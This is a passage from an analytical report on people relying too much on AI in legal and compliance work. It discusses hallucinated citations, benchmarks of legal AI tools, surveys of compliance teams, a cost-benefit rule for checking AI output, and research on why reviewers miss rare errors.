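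All these lists depend on someone noticing the error. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) instead checked citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations after language models arrived. Roughly 6 percent were invalid every year, including the years when only humans wrote them. However, this method cannot easily distinguish an invented case from a real one cited with the wrong volume number, because a search for either citation finds nothing.

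This result sets only a loose limit on how common hallucinated citations were. If AI had invented one citation in every 500, the defective share would have risen only from 6.0 to 6.2 percent, which ordinary variation could hide. The data also end in 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI use. Still, the study shows that lawyers did not cite reliably even before chatbots. An opponent can expose an invented citation by looking it up, but given these results, a court screening every filing would have to separate invented citations from a much larger number of typing errors.

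### When the case is real and the description is false

Sobel, Liu and Park distinguish citations to authorities that do not exist from citations to real authorities that do not support what the lawyer says about them. A search reveals the first kind, but to find the second, someone has to read the decision and understand the argument.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, is an instructive law-firm case from 2026 because the plaintiffs' lawyer corrected a visible error in a brief but left a less visible one. The case was in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles many of the biggest American corporate disputes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with a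 generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

The lawyer now knew that the tool had made errors and which passages were in doubt, and a judge was watching. The quickest way to answer the complaint was to delete what the opponent could prove false at a glance, but that left open the harder question of what the decisions held. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, failed to fix even the simpler error of citing fake cases. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that in June 2026 their corrected brief contained more of them. These episodes show that exposure alone may not make lawyers check their work properly. They don't show how lawyers typically respond to a warning,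 since those who correct their briefs properly seldom make the news.

Legal research products may be shifting errors from invented citations to real citations used wrongly. Most use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a database of real decisions and a language model writes an answer from the results. The citations are therefore usually real, but the model can still misread a decision, cite an overruled one or attach a true statement to the wrong source.

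The first rigorous test of AI legal research tools dates from 2024, when Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 17 to 33 percent. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, although she had joined the majority. One tool's answer repeated the error and elaborated on it. A lawyer who starts with a mistaken belief may thus receive an answer that repeats it and cites a source.

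Later tests were more favourable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI on about 200 questions about US law. The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test does not show whether their products have improved. The results mean that lawyers may have to check research from a tool that is more accurate than they are, which is the difficult case described in the last section. Even the product that scored 78 percent gave many answers that a lawyer should not file without correction.

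Vals AI graded the tools' answers, but over-reliance depends on what people do with those answers. A trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, comes closer to measuring this. In the trial, 127 law students did six legal tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. They were randomly assigned to work with OpenAI's o1-preview (a general model without a legal database), Vincent AI (a research product that retrieves real sources) or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and on most tasks they helped students get more done per hour, in some cases more than twice as much.

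The graders also counted hallucinations in the students' work. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. The students could have removed those errors but did not, so the errors are evidence of over-reliance by outcome. The trial does not show how much the students checked, so Vincent's users may have been no more careful than the others and simply had fewer errors to miss. The students also did not risk a fine or a client's case, although the lawyers in the court cases did and still failed to check.

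Published cases are a poor guide to which errors are common, because they include only the errors that someone exposed. In an analysis of 342 cases from Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found that 91 percent involved invented cases or citations. Suppose court filings contained 100 AI-invented citations and 100 false AI descriptions of real cases, and opponents exposed 60 of the first and 5 of the second. Invented citations would then make up 92 percent of the exposed errors, although the two errors were equally common. The real detection rates are unknown, but invented citations are almost certainly overrepresented. For the same reason, a falling number of cases could mean that lawyers check more, that tools invent less or that the remaining errors are harder to see.

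### Document review in investigations

In an investigation, lawyers collect the emails, messages and files of everyone involved and decide which are relevant. The typical error is missing a relevant document, and lawyers relied too much on software for this work long before AI could write. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron studied lawyers and paralegals who searched about 40,000 documents by keyword for a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20 percent. Many documents used "incident" or "situation" where the lawyers searched for "accident", and the lawyers couldn't tell from the documents they found that others were missing.

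Having people read every document is not a safe alternative to software. Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared human reviewers with programs that learn from examples which documents matter, using collections in which experts had decided which documents were relevant. On average, the reviewers who read everything found 59 percent of the relevant documents, and the teams using software found 77 percent. A department that relies on such software may therefore miss fewer relevant documents than before, but it over-relies if it assumes that none of the rejected documents are relevant.

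Suppose the pump maker investigates a possible bribe and collects 400,000 documents, of which 4,000 are relevant. An AI tool selects 10,000, including 3,200 of the relevant ones. The other 800 are among the 390,000 documents it rejected, which nobody will review one by one. Careful teams check a random sample of them. A sample of 1,500 will contain about three relevant documents on average, which is enough to warn the team that the tool has missed several hundred. But the sample is unlikely to include any particular document. If only one email shows a sales director approving the bribe, and the tool has rejected it, the chance that the sample includes it is less than 0.4 percent.

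In a lawsuit, the other side may notice that a review missed an email about a bribe, because it has its own copy or knows from a witness that the email exists. An internal investigation has no opposing party to catch the omission. The company chooses the tool, searches its own files and writes the report, and the people who remember the email may be glad that nobody has found it. The email might surface years later if a prosecutor seizes the bribe recipient's server. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether the AI overlooked it, the search left out a mailbox or a human reviewer misjudged it.

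AI can also corrupt evidence. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. This was misuse more than misplaced trust, because the officer wanted persuasive text. But any investigator who lets AI summarise interviews can check a witness's account only with the witness or against the recording, whereas a lawyer can look up a case in a public database.

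### Regulatory updates and the Enhesa survey

Compliance departments also have to track changes in the law. The information company Enhesa counted more than 22,000 major regulatory changes worldwide in 2025, about 60 a day. Only a small share apply to any one company, and AI can pick those out and explain what they require. In a typical error, the tool gives the wrong start date for a rule or tells the pump maker that an exemption for small quantities still applies when the new version has removed it. A specialist who reads the rule could catch the error. If nobody does, the company carries on as before, and the mistake may not surface until an inspector visits, if one ever does.

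Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and environment, health and safety for its *State of AI in Regulatory Compliance*, published in October 2026. All worked at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that 40 percent of teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. The survey also found that 76 percent use AI across the whole compliance function or let it run at least one core task on its own.

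These answers are more useful here than surveys of worry or trust because they concern checking. However, they don't measure the rate of over-reliance, because a reminder about a minor reporting form and advice about a banned chemical count equally towards the 40 percent. The respondents were also describing their own teams, and senior people may not know what an analyst does late in the day. "Expert review" could mean a careful comparison with the rule or a quick look by someone with a relevant job title.

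The survey's most striking result links checking to fines. Of the teams that skipped verification entirely, 37 percent reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13 percent of the others. The trade press presented this as cause and effect. EHS Today's headline says that skipping review "results in" higher fines, and Catugal (2026), in *Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks*, warns of the risk in similar terms. (The figures concern how many teams reported a fine, and tell us nothing about the size of the fines.)

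In Enhesa's survey, 37 percent of teams that skip verification reported fines, compared with 13 percent of teams that verify. Skipping checks could well lead to fines, but a survey taken at one moment cannot establish this, because the same figures could arise even if checking had no effect. For example, companies with many factories in many countries might have a 40 percent chance of a fine, and simpler companies a 10 percent chance. The complex companies might also have too many rules to check, and so make up 90 percent of the teams that skip verification and only 10 percent of the teams that verify. The first group would then report fines at a rate of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 percent, and the second at 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 percent.

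The example only works with an extreme split between the two groups, so company complexity probably does not explain the whole difference, but several weaker influences could combine to do so. An understaffed or badly run department may both skip checks and break rules for reasons unrelated to AI. The fine may also have come before the team started using AI. And a team that has just paid a fine has usually examined its own procedures closely, so it may be more willing to admit that it did not verify anything.

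A better study would record how each team checks AI guidance, then follow the team for two years and count only fines traceable to specific guidance. Better still, a large company could randomly assign expert review to half of its medium-risk updates and compare the errors a later audit finds in each half. For now, the survey shows only that many large companies say they act on AI guidance without expert review, and that those that never verify it report more fines, possibly in part because they don't check.

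Enhesa has an interest in the stronger conclusion because it sells regulatory information to compliance teams, and a finding that unverified AI leads to fines helps to sell expert-verified guidance. In a 2025 presentation by Rolim, it also advertised its own AI tools, alongside the slogan that AI should amplify human expertise. The survey also found that 56 percent of teams had experienced a negative outcome from unverified or incorrect AI output, which could include anything from an hour of rework to a penalty.

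### Supplier checks and whistleblower reports

According to Hodge (2026), in *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain*, companies are spending more on AI for due diligence while doubting its accuracy. Their doubts may not help them find the errors, because feedback on supplier checks reveals false alarms but not omissions. If the tool confuses a foundry's director with a convicted fraudster of the same name, the purchasing manager who wants the castings will complain and the foundry will send proof of identity, so the compliance department hears about the error within days. If the tool leaves out the director's bribery trial, the contract goes ahead and no one complains.

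This can distort how a department judges its tool. Suppose that in a year the tool wrongly flags 30 suppliers and wrongly clears 10. The department will learn of nearly all the 30 and perhaps one of the 10. It will conclude that the tool is too cautious and ask the vendor to make it less sensitive, so the tool will clear more bad suppliers. The analysts will have acted reasonably on what they knew. The only way to learn about the other nine is to reread files that have caused no trouble, which busy departments seldom choose to do.

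AI can translate whistleblower reports, summarise them and rank them by urgency. The difficult reports tend to be long and angry. An employee may spend two pages on an unfair manager and mention in one sentence that the manager signs test certificates for pumps nobody has tested. An AI tool may summarise the report as a "conflict with supervisor", which describes most of it correctly, and send it to the human resources queue, where nobody is looking for safety fraud. A case manager who reads only the summary cannot see the sentence about the certificates, which they would probably notice in the original.

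Few public tests cover this kind of work. One comes from EQS Group, which sells compliance and whistleblowing software. Its *AI in Compliance Moves From Hype to Results* describes a benchmark of 120 tasks in ten areas of compliance, including the review of whistleblower cases. EQS later tested four newer models on the same tasks and announced in *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* (2026) that AI "can now reliably handle multi-step compliance workflows". The benchmark may well show that the models have improved, but it is too small to rule out rare and serious mistakes. If each area has twelve tasks, a model that misjudges one whistleblower report in fifty has a 78 percent chance of getting all twelve right.

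The whistleblower can provide a check that the other internal tasks lack, because they know what the report was about. EU law requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee who learns that the company has opened a file on a "conflict with supervisor" can object, or take the test certificates to a regulator. Someone who reported anonymously and never logs in again will not see the feedback, and the company may take their silence as a sign that it has dealt with the matter.

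## How much checking an AI output needs

An analyst who read every file in full would catch most of the errors described so far, but would lose most of the time AI saves. A department therefore has to decide how much checking each kind of output needs, and can make a first estimate by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of missed errors.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an AI output contains a serious error, and L the loss if the organisation acts on that error. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check costs c, mostly in staff time, and has a chance d of catching an error that is there. The expected loss then falls to p × (1 − d) × L, so the check saves p × d × L on average. It is worth doing when

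p × d × L > c

Part of L is a direct loss, D, which occurs even if nobody outside the organisation learns of the error. For example, the pump maker may have to find a new foundry quickly. The rest depends on whether a regulator, court, journalist or customer discovers the error, which happens with probability q. If one does, the organisation pays a penalty F and suffers a reputational loss R, so L = D + q × (F + R). Governance pressure mostly affects q, F and R.

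In this example with invented figures, two pump makers use the same tool to summarise supplier files. In both companies, 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, and a $60 check catches 70 percent of those errors. The check is worth its cost when L, the expected loss from an uncaught error, exceeds $60 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $4,286. Each company would lose $3,000 directly from an error and faces a 5 percent chance that an outsider discovers it. The companies differ only in the additional loss after discovery, in penalties and reputation, which would be $20,000 for the first and $200,000 for the second, which is better known.

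| | First company | Second company | Second company, weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and reputational loss (F + R) | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss from an error (L) | $4,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Chance that the check catches it (d) | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Loss above which the check pays | $4,286 | $4,286 | $15,000 |
| Average saving from a $60 check | $56 | $182 | $52 |

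Only the second company has a financial reason to check. A listed company may be in a similar position, since its legal duties can raise F. But in the last column, the second company's reviewers have become tired or hurried and catch only 20 percent of the errors, so the same $60 check now costs more than it saves, despite the high stakes. The company could stop checking or redesign the review to raise d again.

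The same comparison applies to a more thorough check. If reading the whole file costs $300 and catches 90 percent of errors, the second company would pay an extra $240 to raise d by 20 percentage points. The increase is worth only 0.02 × 0.2 × $13,000 = $52. The full reading would be worth its cost only for suppliers where an error could cost more than $60,000.

People say they want higher standards where more is at stake. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a 2024 survey in which 24.1 percent of 170 respondents called accuracy extremely important in the AI tools they use for work, and 8.8 percent did so for tools in their personal lives. Respondents who relied more on AI at work were less likely to set a stricter standard for work than for personal use. The survey measured opinions, not whether respondents checked AI outputs.

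*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) applies similar reasoning to lawyers. It argues that they still check AI-written briefs because court sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. This is probably true of many lawyers but not all, since new court cases over unchecked briefs keep appearing. Some lawyers may greatly underestimate p or q.

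### Unknown error rates, repeated errors and losses to outsiders

The rule requires a value for p, and departments rarely have a good estimate. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems still fail at some tasks that look simple while succeeding at harder ones, so a lawyer cannot infer p from how difficult a task would be for a person. Error rates also vary within one field of law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models did well on established contract principles and older cases, but their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7 percent on recent changes to statutes. At that rate, the $60 check would pay for itself whenever an error could cost more than about $270.

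Access to the right documents doesn't guarantee a low p either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its users supply. The tool had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, but 66 percent of its answers had problems. That figure includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, so it isn't a hallucination rate, though an incomplete answer can also lose a case.

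A department can estimate its own p by checking a sample, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 3 percent of summaries are wrong, a random sample of 100 will still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The $60 check would be worth its cost to the first company at 3 percent but not at 2 percent, so even if the company found no errors in such a sample, it would not know for certain whether the check was worthwhile. A department that has never checked has even less information, so a few checks can be worth doing to learn about p, even when each one costs slightly more than it saves.

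Without such data, people decide how much to check based on experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Their reports may be inaccurate, and the link may run the other way, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. If experience does drive checking, a team that happens not to have encountered a serious error will check too little until it does.

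The rule also treats errors in different files as independent, but software often repeats its mistakes. For example, the tool might misread one country's company register and leave out minority owners in 200 of the first company's files. At $4,000 each, the errors would cost $800,000. Even if the chance of such a flaw is one in a thousand, checking an early file is worth 0.001 × 0.7 × $800,000 = $560, provided the reviewer recognises the pattern and the company then corrects the rest. This is a reason to check heavily when a tool, a model version or a type of document is new.

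Repeating an error across files also makes discovery more likely. If 20 files contain the same error and outsiders have an independent 5 percent chance of finding it in each file, they have a 64 percent chance of finding it at least once. An authority that finds it in one file will probably ask for the others.

The most serious gap in the rule is that L includes only the organisation's own losses. An AI error can also harm a client, an employee whose complaint goes to the wrong queue, a supplier that loses a contract because of a false match, or someone who works next to an untested pump. A lawyer may be fined for an unchecked mistake, but the law lecturer Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) points out that it could cost the client millions or lead to prison, in his University of Auckland commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*.

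Suppose an error at the first company would also cost outsiders $50,000. A $60 check would then save the company and outsiders together 0.014 × $54,000 = $756 on average. The company itself would still save only $56 on average, less than the check costs, so it skips the check. It is clearly over-relying on AI once the outsiders' losses are counted, though not by its own accounts. The "cost of an error" has to include those losses if over-reliance is to mean more than a company making bad business decisions.

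Penalties can narrow this gap by making the company pay for harm to others. Because the company expects to be caught only one time in twenty, F would have to rise by $1 million for the company to count the outsiders' $50,000 in full. For the same reason, a fine equal to the harm does little when discovery is unlikely. A rise of about $5,700 would be enough to make this particular check worth its cost, but the larger figure matters for decisions about more expensive checks.

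### Why people miss rare errors

The example kept d fixed while p varied, but in practice d may fall as errors become rarer. The best evidence for this comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with a rare target (present in 1 to 30 percent of images) to searches with a target present in about half. Earlier experiments of this kind had found that rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

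People seem to miss rare targets because, after many images without one, they demand more evidence before reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues found that the amount of evidence people demanded rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from their surroundings.

The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback repeatedly showed them how rare the targets were. Legal reviewers seldom get immediate feedback, so the average may overstate the effect for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. But expertise gave no clear protection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, and that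 the effect has been hard to reduce.

People seem especially likely to miss things that are extremely rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A compliance reviewer looks for many kinds of error too, and each kind may be very rare even if errors as a whole are not.

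Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. A reviewer who demands too much evidence should object more readily, while one whose mind wanders may need shorter sessions.

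Adding reviewers does not always reduce the number of problems missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of up to seven students missed even more. If three people each independently have a 48.9 percent chance of spotting a problem, at least two of them will spot it 48.4 percent of the time. Voting reduces misses only when individuals are more likely than not to spot a problem. It did reduce misses in the experiment when cancerous cells were more common.

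Companies can avoid this problem by letting a single reviewer's objection stop a file. Two independent reviewers, each with the same 48.9 percent chance of catching an error, would then catch 74 percent of errors together. But reviewers who see the same fluent summary and expect the same low error rate are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. The rule would also stop more good files.

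Legal review differs from visual search because a lawyer can look up a doubtful statement. *EduPanel* (2026) involves a judgement closer to a compliance rating. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Although about a quarter of the ratings they examined were wrong, the experts caught only 44 percent of the planted errors. They caught 29 percent of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55 percent of four-point errors.

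The experts also disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings. At the pump makers' error rate, similar reviewers would catch about 9 of the 20 wrong summaries in every 1,000 and raise 98 false alarms. If each false alarm costs $100 to resolve, that adds almost $10 to the average cost of a check. Reviewers may also learn from the false alarms that their doubts are usually mistaken.

### When a better tool gets less attention

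A more accurate tool should let fewer errors through unless d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, falls too far. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 summaries are wrong and reviewers catch 70 percent of those 200 errors, so 60 get through. If a new version halves the error rate but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of the 100 remaining errors, 80 get through.

The best-known experiment on this problem used prediction algorithms from before the spread of AI chatbots. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which a separate test had measured, from 44 job applications each. Each recruiter was randomly assigned AI recommendations that were always right, right about 85 percent of the time, or right about 75 percent of the time, or was given no recommendations. Those with AI knew how accurate it was and practised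 with it before the 32 applications that counted.

Recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate spent more time on each application than those whose AI was 85 percent accurate, and tended to open more of the information. Their judgements were also slightly better, a difference that was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua scored the recruiters' confidence along with their decisions, but not when he scored only whether each decision was right. Most of the benefit came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from the AI's advice.

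Popular accounts have made the result sound worse than it was. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua actually found that both imperfect AIs improved performance on average compared with no AI. The experiment supports a warning about reduced effort, but not a general policy of buying worse tools.

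Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why the effort falls. A person can follow the AI or put in effort C to find the right answer for certain, and a right answer is worth 1. Investigating is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C, which is the checking rule with d and L both set to 1. If C is 0.1, the person investigates cases where the AI leaves more than 10 percent doubt and accepts the rest. As the AI improves, fewer cases exceed 10 percent, and more of the remaining errors go through unexamined. In this model, combined accuracy is lowest when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, because the person investigates everything when the AI is useless and a perfect AI makes no errors.

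A recruiter who behaves this way is weighing their own effort against their own gain. The bonus for accuracy was at most $20, while a bad hire could cost an employer far more. The same gap exists in a legal department, where the company loses L if the summary is wrong, but the supervisor spends c in time and attention to check it. The supervisor may therefore not find it worthwhile to do a check that would benefit the company.

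### When correcting an error takes work

Looking for an error takes time, and correcting it takes more. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) separated the two tasks in the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants saw tables from company reports along with greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether each figure was right. Half only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the others also had to type the correct ones.

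People made fewer corrections when they had to type them. They accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68 percent with the typing requirement and 66 percent without it, a difference that disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Even if accuracy is equal, a legal department can be worse off when more of the mistakes are missed errors. If accepting an error costs $13,000 and rejecting a good summary costs $100, one missed error costs as much as 130 false alarms.

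Many approval systems impose the same extra work on people who reject an output. A supervisor can approve the foundry summary with one click, but to reject it has to write an explanation and return the file. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the correction to someone else, so that the person who judges the output doesn't save work by marking it "correct".

The chance of catching an error depended heavily on its type. Participants caught 82 percent of wrong or swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. With the pump makers' error rate (p) and checking cost (c), a check with an 82 percent chance of catching an error (d) is worth its cost if the error would cause a loss of more than about $3,660. If d is 31 percent, the loss has to exceed $9,677. Legal errors often require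 similar understanding, since a reviewer has to understand an exemption to notice that the tool has misapplied it. The participants were online workers with no special training, and specialists would presumably do better.

Time spent on the task was a poor indicator of how well people checked. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. People who spent longer overall were somewhat more accurate after the researchers controlled for other factors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A manager therefore cannot estimate d from a log of how long each file was open.

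A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75, and many people may have thought they couldn't win it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rare targets earned higher rewards than common ones, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Rewards may work better when they apply to the specific errors people tend to miss. Either way, a larger penalty for the company raises L in the rule without necessarily raising d.

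Noticing an error also helps only if staff then correct it successfully. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-aid payments in which an AI flags 80 percent of the detectable errors and staff correctly fix 80 percent of those, which removes 64 percent of the detectable errors. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors if either figure was lowered to 60 percent, compared with 21 if that figure was 100 percent. Even perfect flagging did not reduce the kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

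### Whether checking cancels the time saved

If important work needs thorough checking, AI may save little time where it matters most. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) makes this argument about legal practice. AI models have no built-in link to the facts, and users cannot see how they reach an answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty and must not mislead a court, so they have to verify what the tool produces, and more important outputs need more verification. Yuvaraj subtracts this effort from the efficiency gain and concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

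Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of ten hours of legal research that an AI completes almost at once. The answer cites 25 cases. A lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more (about 19 minutes per case). But a lawyer who did the research by hand would also have had to read the cases, so only the checking that AI adds should count against it, not the full eight hours.

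*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), published on the Canadian legal website Slaw, makes a similar objection. It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, even with verification. It adds that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take with and without AI, relies on older tests of tools that have since improved, and says little about in-house lawyers who never go to court. It also points out that people make mistakes, and that some litigators have long copied citations from old briefs without reading the cases.

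A practitioner replied in the comments that invented cases create a new kind of work. A real case is easy to find, but a lawyer may search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist. Checking also has to cover what the AI left out. Omissions are the more lasting problem, because a full legal database usually exposes an invented citation quickly.

The second pump maker's case shows that whether the tool saves money depends on how often analysts make errors themselves. Suppose the tool saves $90 of an analyst's time per summary. The check costs $60, and the errors that escape it cost an average of 0.02 × 0.3 × $13,000 = $78. Compared with an analyst who never makes mistakes, the tool loses the company $48 per summary. But if analysts make serious errors in 1 percent of their summaries and nobody checks them, those errors cost an average of $130 per summary, and the tool with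 its check comes out $82 ahead. The break-even point is a serious error rate of about 0.4 percent among analysts. Few departments know whether their staff's error rate is above or below that figure.

The disagreement is therefore largely about facts that nobody has measured well. The time savings in the law-student trial by Schwarcz and colleagues are only weak evidence against the strongest version of Yuvaraj's claim, because it is unclear how much the students checked the AI's output. A good test would time experienced lawyers on the same matters with and without AI, require them to reach the same standard of accuracy, and count the errors left in both sets of work.

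How much checking an AI output needs probably depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives three reasons why AI will not automatically make legal outcomes cheaper: professional regulation, the tendency of opposing sides to match each other's efforts, and human oversight. Cheaper checks could change this. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that detect hallucinations in legal citations. If 2 percent of files contained a serious error, and such a program cost $2 per file and caught 30 percent of those errors, it would pay for itself when an error cost more than about $333. Yuvaraj doubts that automated checks remove the problem, since they may have the same flaws as the tools they check. They can still be worth running, as long as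 staff don't treat a clean result as proof that the cases support the argument.

Yuvaraj's argument also implies that departments have an incentive to skip checks. If a department buys a tool to save $90 per file and proper checking costs $60, skipping the check triples the visible saving, from $30 to $90. The extra losses appear only later, and some fall on other people.

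## Why listed companies report more concern

In White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025), 55 percent of respondents from listed companies named over-reliance on AI as a concern, compared with 35 percent from private organisations. The survey suggests this may be because listed companies answer to more outsiders, which could give their lawyers and compliance staff more reason to worry. That explanation may well be right, but the survey did not test it, and company size could explain the gap about as well.

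### What the survey asked

The survey covers 265 senior compliance, legal and risk professionals around the world. Mergermarket, a financial news and data service, interviewed some by telephone, and White & Case surveyed the rest online. Sixty percent worked for listed companies, and 54 percent for organisations headquartered in the United States. The US share was 60 percent among telephone respondents and 35 percent among online respondents, which implies that about three-quarters of the responses came by telephone. The survey closed before May 2025, so the answers are more than a year and a half old.

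Respondents could choose any number of concerns about using AI in compliance and investigations. The most common was data protection (64 percent), followed by inaccuracy (57 percent), over-reliance (47 percent), poor access to the company's own data (44 percent), bias (27 percent) and misuse (22 percent). Only 2 percent had no concerns.

The answer option began with the word "overreliance" but explained it as "striking the correct balance between automation and human processes", which could also cover relying on AI too little. A general counsel whose lawyers still rewrite every AI summary could have chosen it for that reason. Most people probably responded to the word "overreliance", but some of the 47 percent may have meant something else.

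Respondents can also be concerned whether checking at their company is good or bad. One may worry because colleagues approve summaries they haven't read, and another because a careful review has just caught a bad summary, but both would count towards the 55 percent.

White & Case wrote that the finding "may indicate" that listed companies are more aware of strict governance expectations and of the damage that poorly supervised AI could do to their reputation and their standing with regulators. This explanation is reasonable, but the published questions did not ask people why they were concerned. White & Case is also a law firm that advises companies on compliance, so it benefits if they take governance pressure seriously.

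### How large the gap might be

Of the 265 respondents, 60 percent (159 people) were from listed companies. About 87 of them (55 percent) named over-reliance as a concern, compared with about 37 of the other 106 (35 percent). Weighting the two percentages by group size gives 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 35 = 47, which matches the published total. This suggests that everyone answered the question, including people whose organisations did not use AI. White & Case put several other questions only to the 168 respondents whose organisations used AI, and marked each with a footnote. The question about concerns has no such footnote.

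If the respondents were a random sample, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 159 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 106) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 8 to 32 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but its size is uncertain. A real difference of 8 points would need much less explaining than one of 32.

The sample was not random, and the formula does not account for that. People who agree to an interview about compliance may be more interested in it than their peers, and this difference may not be the same at private and listed companies. A larger survey that recruited people the same way would narrow the interval but would not remove any such bias.

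The survey also gives the difference between listed and private organisations for only one of the six concerns. If the writers looked at all six and reported the most striking difference, it probably overstates the true one. The missing figures would also help show whether the difference is specific to over-reliance. Respondents chose 2.6 concerns on average. Suppose that those from listed companies chose 3.0 and the others 2.0, and that over-reliance made up the same share of the choices in both groups. Then 54 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second would have named it, almost exactly as in the survey. In that case, listed companies would be more worried about AI in general, or their staff more willing to tick boxes, but they would not be especially concerned about over-reliance.

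The mix of telephone and online answers could have had a similar effect. People tend to agree with more items when an interviewer reads each one aloud than when they read the list on a screen. If listed companies were more likely to answer by telephone, that alone would have widened the gap. The survey does not report concerns separately for telephone and online responses.

### Company size, AI use and other explanations

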